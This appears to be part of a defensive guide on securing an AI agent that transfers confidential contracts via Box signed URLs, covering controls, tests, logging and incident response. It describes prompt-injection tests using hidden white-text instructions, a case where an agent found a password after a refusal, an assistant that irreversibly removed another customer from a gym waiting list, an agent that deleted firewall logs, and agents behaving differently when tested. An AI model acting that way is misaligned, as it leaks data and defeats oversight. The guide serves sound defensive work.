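Software should list everyone who can read the deal folder, including group members, outside guests and anyone with a sharing link, and compare that list with the people allowed to see the contracts. A person should settle any differences. The results from Baek and colleagues are a good reason not to leave this judgment to the agent. The check should run again just before each batch, in case someone has added a guest.

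#### Copy and verify before deleting

The transfer software should confirm that the destination folder exists, use a different name for each file and refuse to overwrite anything. Any one of these would probably have saved most of Gupta's files.

For an unchanged copy, the software can compare hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Adding a cover page changes the hash, so the edited contracts need a different test. The software can check that each finished contract opens, has one more page than the original and contains the same text after the cover page. A person should also look at a few of the contracts, since matching text doesn't show that a signature or a diagram survived.

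The contracts job doesn't require deleting the originals, so the agent shouldn't have permission to delete them. If a job requires moving files rather than copying them, a person or a separate program can delete the originals after the checks pass, ideally some weeks later. The finished copies in the sandbox must also be kept until the uploads have passed the same checks.

#### Stop at a refusal

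An agent needs some freedom to retry, or every network fault would halt the batch. The company should decide in advance which errors the agent may handle and which should end the attempt.

| What happens | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The link expires | Request one new link for the same file from the same tool |
| The connection times out | Repeat the same transfer a fixed number of times |
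| The service denies access | Stop work on that file and report it |
| Security software or a scanner blocks the file | Stop the batch until a person has looked at the file |
| The destination folder is missing | Stop the batch without creating or choosing another folder |
| A file with the same name already exists | Leave both files alone and report the conflict |

These rules belong in the agent's instructions, which shouldn't also tell it to succeed at any cost. The harness should also enforce them by ending the run after a refusal and withholding any tool that offers another route. The password the MegaCorp agent found is another reason to start the sandbox without secrets.

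The company should also make sure that the approved route works. The agents in the Glow Labs study had a legitimate task but no supported way to finish it. Sending two or three harmless files through the whole process would expose a gap like that before an agent looks for its own way around it.

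## What a high-trust environment must provide, and how to check it

Box reserves signed URLs for a "high-trust environment" but doesn't explain how to tell whether a setup counts as one, so a company can restrict its agent in all these ways and still not know whether it qualifies. It is a poor test to check only that the agent runs on the company's own network and works for its own staff, though that is the obvious reading of the term.

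### Why being inside the network isn't enough

Zero trust is an approach to security in which nobody gets access just for being inside the company's network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* assumes that an attacker is already inside and that a network the company owns is no more trustworthy than any other, so a request from the office has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.

NIST illustrates the problem with an airport. Passengers pass one security check, and then everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted. NIST calls such an area an "implicit trust zone" and recommends keeping it as small as possible, because the checkpoint can't apply more rules to people who have already passed it. An agent that signs in once and then requests 1,000 links is in a similar position, because its sign-in stays valid even if a planted instruction takes effect at contract 212.

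Box checks the analyst's permissions on every request, but someone also has to check whether the file is part of the job.

Zero trust still allows for degrees of confidence. NIST recognises that a company-owned device can provide evidence about itself that justifies more confidence in its request than in the same request from an unknown machine. It also recognises that cutting off all network access would usually be too restrictive, so every organisation must accept some risk. NIST notes that a US government programme for securing internet connections lets the definition of "trust" vary between computing contexts.

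A high-trust environment can be defined as one where the company controls the users, runtime, inputs, destinations and credentials, and has evidence that those controls hold even when the agent tries to get past them. This trust is in the environment rather than the agent, so a year of good behaviour by the agent doesn't establish it. Adding a tool or changing a network rule can mean the environment no longer meets the definition.

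### What the vendors ask for

Box's main requirement is that an administrator turn on the signed-URL feature, which is off by default, by enabling `get_upload_url` and `get_download_url` in the MCP server settings. An agent that only uploads new reports presumably needs just `get_upload_url`. Enabling the tools doesn't prove that the administrator checked the sandbox or the network first.

NVIDIA's red team lists eight controls in rough order of importance: access control on the agent, a sandbox, default-deny egress, keeping secrets out of reach, vetted package sources, minimal tools, minimal storage and a recent model. That order makes sense, since the team reports from experience that nearly all frontier models can still be subverted with enough time and expertise.

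OpenAI puts more weight on the agent's assigned task. It wants each agent to have an identity separate from any employee's and to get its authority from the task, even if the credential that identifies it permits more. Actions with serious consequences, such as moving sensitive data, need a new grant of authority or a stronger approval.

| | Box | NVIDIA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start the agent | Users of an integration that an administrator has enabled | Specific, authenticated users | Users or systems that the company has chosen |
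| What authority it has | The signed-in user's or a service account's, within set scopes | The user's, reduced to the minimum | Only what the task needs |
| Human approval | Administrator opt-in for the feature | Not among the eight controls | Before consequential actions |
| What the records show | User and application | Not among the eight controls | Person, agent, task, action and effect |

The sources disagree most about how much access the agent should have. Box gives interactive assistants the user's permissions, and an agent set up that way could reach everything the analyst can. NVIDIA would also match the agent's permissions to the user's, but says they should be minimal. OpenAI's approach is the safest for the contracts because it would limit the agent to 500 files, but it takes the most work because it requires a way to identify which files belong to the job.

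A service account with access to only the relevant folders provides most of what a high-trust environment needs. Box warns against using a service account as a "hidden superuser" for an interactive agent. If the account could open the whole archive, any employee who could talk to the agent could read documents that Box would not show them directly.

These three lists complement each other fairly well. NVIDIA's covers the machine, OpenAI's covers the task, and Box's covers the storage account. A company that followed only NVIDIA's list could have an excellent sandbox but no record of who approved the transfer.

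### What official guidance recommends

The strictest official advice would probably rule out using an agent to move five hundred confidential contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The US co-authors were the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

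For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering methods that may carry less risk than an agent. This is good advice for adding 500 identical cover pages, which the single-purpose program can do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say a person should review or approve actions such as network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. The company could approve the list of files, the storage hosts and the deal folder once per batch, instead of giving 1,000 separate approvals, and require a new approval for anything else. This seems consistent with the guidance, which leaves the choice of approval points to the system's designers or operators, but the agencies don't discuss batch approval.

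NIST has no equivalent set of rules for agents. Its January 2026 notice was a request for information and created no duties. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents and wanted guidance on implementation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists their most common requests, including scoped credentials, a policy layer that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, monitoring with rollback, and a standard depth of assessment. Since respondents were still asking for a standard assessment, Box probably had none to point its customers to.

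OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories of risk, coded ASI01 to ASI10, which a reviewer can use to look for gaps in a test plan. The most relevant for the contracts are goal hijacking (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), abuse of identity and privilege (ASI03), supply-chain weaknesses (ASI04) and unexpected code execution (ASI05).

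ASI09, which is easier to overlook, covers agents whose confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions. The approval screen should therefore use ordinary software, not the agent's summary, to show the actual files, destination and readers.

#### Which duties are binding

For an ordinary company, all of this is advice. In their disclaimer, the agencies describe their guidance as general and not legal advice. A company can depart from it but should write down why. Binding duties come from laws, regulators and the company's own agreements. The 500 contracts may forbid sharing their text with a third party such as a model provider, so the company should check them before anyone designs a sandbox.

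If the contracts belong to a US hospital and some have patient records attached, HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies. It requires the hospital to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, and to give each user a unique identifier. A separate identifier for each agent task is good advice, but HIPAA doesn't require it. The hospital also needs a suitable agreement with any company that handles the records on its behalf, which would probably include the model provider. If unsecured records leak, the hospital must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days.

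### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who asks whether the agent has access control will probably hear "yes". It's better to ask for a demonstration, preferably one in which the control blocks an unauthorized request.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Only named people may start the agent | A refused request from an employee who isn't on the list | "It's only on the internal network" |
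| An administrator has enabled only the tools the job needs | The current settings, with the name of the person who approved them | An email saying that the vendor's defaults are safe |
| Each job has its own identity and limits | A refused request for a file that the analyst can open but the job doesn't include | A log showing only the analyst's name |
| A person approves external or irreversible actions | The approval screen, and a failed attempt to change the file list afterwards | A line in the agent's instructions telling it to ask |
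| Logs connect each transfer to a person and a job | One test transfer traced from request to destination, and a failed attempt by the agent to edit the log | A folder of chat transcripts |
| The company can withdraw access quickly | A timed drill in which a working credential stops working | A written procedure that nobody has tried |
| Isolation, egress and token limits | Results of the tests described below | A diagram of the system |

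#### Giving a job its own identity

The job needs an identifier from the moment the analyst's request is approved until the last check on the finished files. For the contracts, it could work like this:

1. The analyst submits the list of 500 files and the deal folder. Software outside the agent creates a job number and stores the list beside it.
2. The data owner approves that exact list. If anyone changes it later, the approval lapses.
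3. The agent's program identifies itself to the credential broker and presents the job number.
4. For each transfer, the broker checks the file against the list before it requests a link.
5. When the job ends, the broker refuses any further request that carries its number.

Box records the user and the application behind each transfer, but not a job number. If the company follows Box's advice to create dedicated credentials for each integration, and only the contracts agent uses a given integration, the application name in Box's log identifies that agent. The company's own software still has to record which job the agent was working on.

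#### Approving actions that can't be undone

An agent can take irreversible actions while doing roughly what someone asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant booking gym classes. The assistant made changes that let it reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and it couldn't undo the removal.

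Once someone outside the company has read a contract uploaded to the deal folder, deleting the file won't undo the disclosure. The company should therefore treat any upload that outsiders can see as irreversible and get approval before the first one.

### Testing the limits

The tests should use the same identity, tools and network rules as the real job, but only dummy contracts. Box also recommends using sample files for early trials and testing under the identity the agent will use. An administrator's account could make a test pass or fail for the wrong reason.

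Every test that the environment blocks a forbidden action needs a matching test that it allows a permitted one. If an expired link to the storage service fails, the tester should confirm that a fresh one works, because a broken network connection could also have caused the failure.

#### Fake secrets

The tester puts unique fake passwords in places the agent has no reason to use, such as a settings file in the sandbox and a document outside the approved list. After the run, software searches for the passwords and their base64 versions in the uploads, the agent's replies, the proxy's records and the requests sent to the model.

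Finding a fake password in a request to the model shows that the agent read something it didn't need, but doesn't prove that anyone outside the company's approved providers received it. If the password also appears in the deal folder, the job has failed.

#### A harmless hidden instruction

One dummy contract contains a sentence in white type telling the agent to fetch a blank page from a web server that the company owns but hasn't approved for this job. If the request reaches the server, the egress control has failed. If the proxy blocks the request, the model followed the instruction but the control worked. If the agent never tries, the model resisted the instruction, but the trial didn't test the proxy.

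If a company tests only through the agent, a request may fail because the model declined to make it, and the company may wrongly conclude that the network is secure. The tester should therefore run the same request directly from the sandbox's shell to check whether the network blocks it.

#### Forbidden destinations

The blank page tests an unapproved host, and a harder test uses an approved one. The tester opens a second Box account, obtains an upload token for it and tries to send a dummy contract there from the sandbox. As with Mandiant's GitHub test, a company that blocks only unknown domains could pass the first test but fail this one.

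The tester should also try a DNS lookup for a name the company controls, a connection to an internal system, and a redirect from an approved address to a forbidden one.

#### Expired and reused links

The tester requests a download link, uses it once and then tries it again. The second attempt should fail and raise an alert. The tester leaves another link unused for sixteen minutes, just over the fifteen that Box's printed example appears to allow. That link should then fail too.

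Two more tests can answer questions that Box's description leaves open. The tester can try a fresh link from a computer outside the company. If it works, tying the link to the user's session doesn't restrict who can use it. The tester can also request a link, end the session and then try the link. If it still works, ending the session doesn't withdraw links already issued, and the incident plan has to allow for that.

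### What 100 clean trials show

Suppose the agent reads 100 contracts with hidden instructions and never follows one. Its true failure rate might still not be zero. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 100 trials gives:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

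The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

A 3% rate isn't reassuring for a large batch. If 50 real contracts contained planted instructions and each had a 2.95% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 78%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in 100 trials, the bound would be about 4.7%.

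The calculation also assumes that the test attacks resemble the real ones. Running the same hidden sentence 100 times measures only that sentence.

The bound can be misleading. Heaton described a test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode with 720 clean runs, which by this formula would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, but the attack Rehberger designed afterwards usually worked.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may also behave differently when they are being tested, and that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations. They consider that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

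This is a good reason to spend more of the testing time on the enforced limits, because whether a proxy blocks an unapproved address doesn't depend on how persuasive the contract was. But a blocked request shows only that one route is closed, and a later software update could reopen it, so the company should repeat the tests whenever the model, tools, permissions or network rules change.

### Logs that can reconstruct a transfer

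If a contract turns up in the wrong place, investigators need to know who started the job, which link carried the file and where it went. The harness, the proxy and the storage service each log part of this, so their logs have to share enough fields for investigators to join them.

| Field | What to record for contract 317 |
|---|---|
| Time | When the request started and finished, using synchronised clocks |
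| Person | The analyst's account and the approver's |
| Agent | Its identity, software version and model |
| Job | The job number and the approved list it refers to |
| File | The storage service's file number, and hashes of the original and finished copies |
| Action | Download or upload, and the tool that requested it |
| Token | A fingerprint of the link or token, never the value itself |
| Destination | The host, the account and the folder |
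| Decision | Whether the request was allowed, and under which rule |
| Result | Success or failure, and the number of bytes |

The fingerprint can be a hash of the link or token. The harness computes it when the link arrives, and a proxy that can read the traffic computes it again when the agent uses the link. Matching hashes show that both records concern the same link, and nobody can use the hash to download the contract. Box's log may not contain the fingerprint, so investigators would probably have to match its entries by file, user, application and time.

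These fields cover most of what others recommend collecting. Mandiant's list, reported by Help Net Security, includes agents' use of tokens, access to sensitive assets and network egress. OpenAI also recommends logging approvals and the material effect of each action. It advises keeping private content out of the logs where possible, since a reference to contract 317 is usually enough without its text. NIST's zero trust guidance warns that stored monitoring data itself becomes a target.

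The agent must not be able to change the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write across the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A separate collector can receive copies of events as they happen.

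#### Alerts worth having

Links and transfers should match exactly, apart from recorded retries. A link that the agent requested but never used may have gone to someone else.

| Event | Why it matters | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses a link because someone has used it | A thief may have used it first | Pause the job and stop issuing links |
| The agent requests a file outside the approved list | The agent may be following a planted instruction | Refuse the request and pause the job |
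| A fake secret appears in an outgoing file or request | The agent has read something outside its task | Block the transfer and stop the batch |
| Links and transfers don't match | A link may be in someone else's hands | Hold the next batch |
| Activity continues after the job has ended | Revocation failed, or someone has stolen a credential | Disable the integration |
| Log records stop while the job is running | The collector has failed or someone has interfered with it | Pause the job |

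Pausing a job is easy to reverse, so software can do it without waiting for a person. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance. For example, software shouldn't delete files from the deal folder on its own, because that could destroy evidence or the only finished copies.

### What to do after a suspected leak

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its credentials, and cancelling its credentials doesn't necessarily stop a transfer already in progress. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, and the company has to do both. A sensible order for the contracts job is:

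1. **Pause the agent and cut off its network connection.** Keep the sandbox, even if the normal procedure is to delete it after each batch.
2. **Stop the broker and the MCP server from issuing new links.** Then end the agent's sessions and revoke its longer-lived credentials. Try one of them afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.
3. **Save the evidence.** Copy the sandbox's disk and the logs to a place that the agent's accounts can't reach.
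4. **Work out what left.** Match each link to a file and a destination, starting with reused links and refused requests. Check whether other jobs used the same credentials.
5. **Limit the damage.** Replace any exposed passwords, remove misplaced files after recording where they were, and restore damaged copies from the originals.
6. **Tell the people who need to know.** The data owner and the company's lawyers should hear as soon as a leak seems likely, because legal deadlines may already be running.
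7. **Fix the cause and repeat the failed test.** A named person then decides whether the job may resume.

Revocation comes before the investigation because a thief may need only seconds to use a live link. Someone on duty should have the authority to take the first two steps without asking the analyst or waiting for proof.

The company should practise revoking access with a dummy leak and time how long it takes. If revocation takes twenty minutes, a leaked link that expires after fifteen will stop working before the team finishes. The delay would matter much more for a leaked credential that lets an attacker keep requesting new links.

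### Three versions of the contracts job

#### Approve: a fixed program adds the pages

This version uses the reading model, which has no tools, and the single-purpose program, both described earlier. The model supplies two names for each contract, and the program does the rest. The program accepts only the 500 approved files and can't overwrite anything.

The reviewer should approve this version once the tests pass and the company has confirmed that it may send the text to the model provider. A planted instruction could still put the wrong name on a cover page, so a person should check a sample. The model takes no actions of its own, which addresses much of the agencies' concern about giving agents sensitive work.

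#### Approve with conditions: the edits vary

In this version, some contracts need a cover page, others need a schedule replaced, and a few need their pages reordered. A fixed program can't handle them all, so the agent uses a shell in a disposable sandbox. The agent receives signed URLs, and the proxy permits only links and upload tokens issued for this job.

This is the kind of deployment for which Box's phrase "high-trust environment" seems reasonable, provided that the evidence exists. The reviewer should attach these conditions:

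- The first run uses 20 of the least sensitive contracts, and a person checks every result and log entry before the larger batches start.
- The data owner approves the file list and the readers of the deal folder before each batch.
- The security team completes a revocation drill before the first real contract enters the sandbox.
- Approval ends with the job, or earlier if anyone changes the model, tools, permissions or destinations.
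- The data owner accepts in writing that the agent could still copy text from one approved contract into another.

The company should also leave out any contract whose disclosure it couldn't tolerate. If neither the proxy nor a transfer gateway can distinguish the company's upload tokens from an attacker's, the reviewer should refuse this version.

#### Refuse: the agent runs on the analyst's laptop

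Here the agent can use the analyst's whole Box account, a shell on her laptop and an open internet connection. She approves commands as they appear. The case for allowing this may sound strong because she is a senior employee, the company manages the laptop, she works in the office, and the agent has caused no problems for months.

None of this limits what one sentence in a contract could make the agent do. The setup would fail the forbidden-destination test on the first attempt, so running 100 trials is unnecessary. A stronger model would reduce the risk, but the reviewer should still refuse the setup, because a single successful attack would expose everything the analyst can read.

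She still has 500 contracts to finish. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. When refusing her request, the reviewer should therefore offer her the fixed program, or have someone add the most urgent cover pages by hand until the program is ready.
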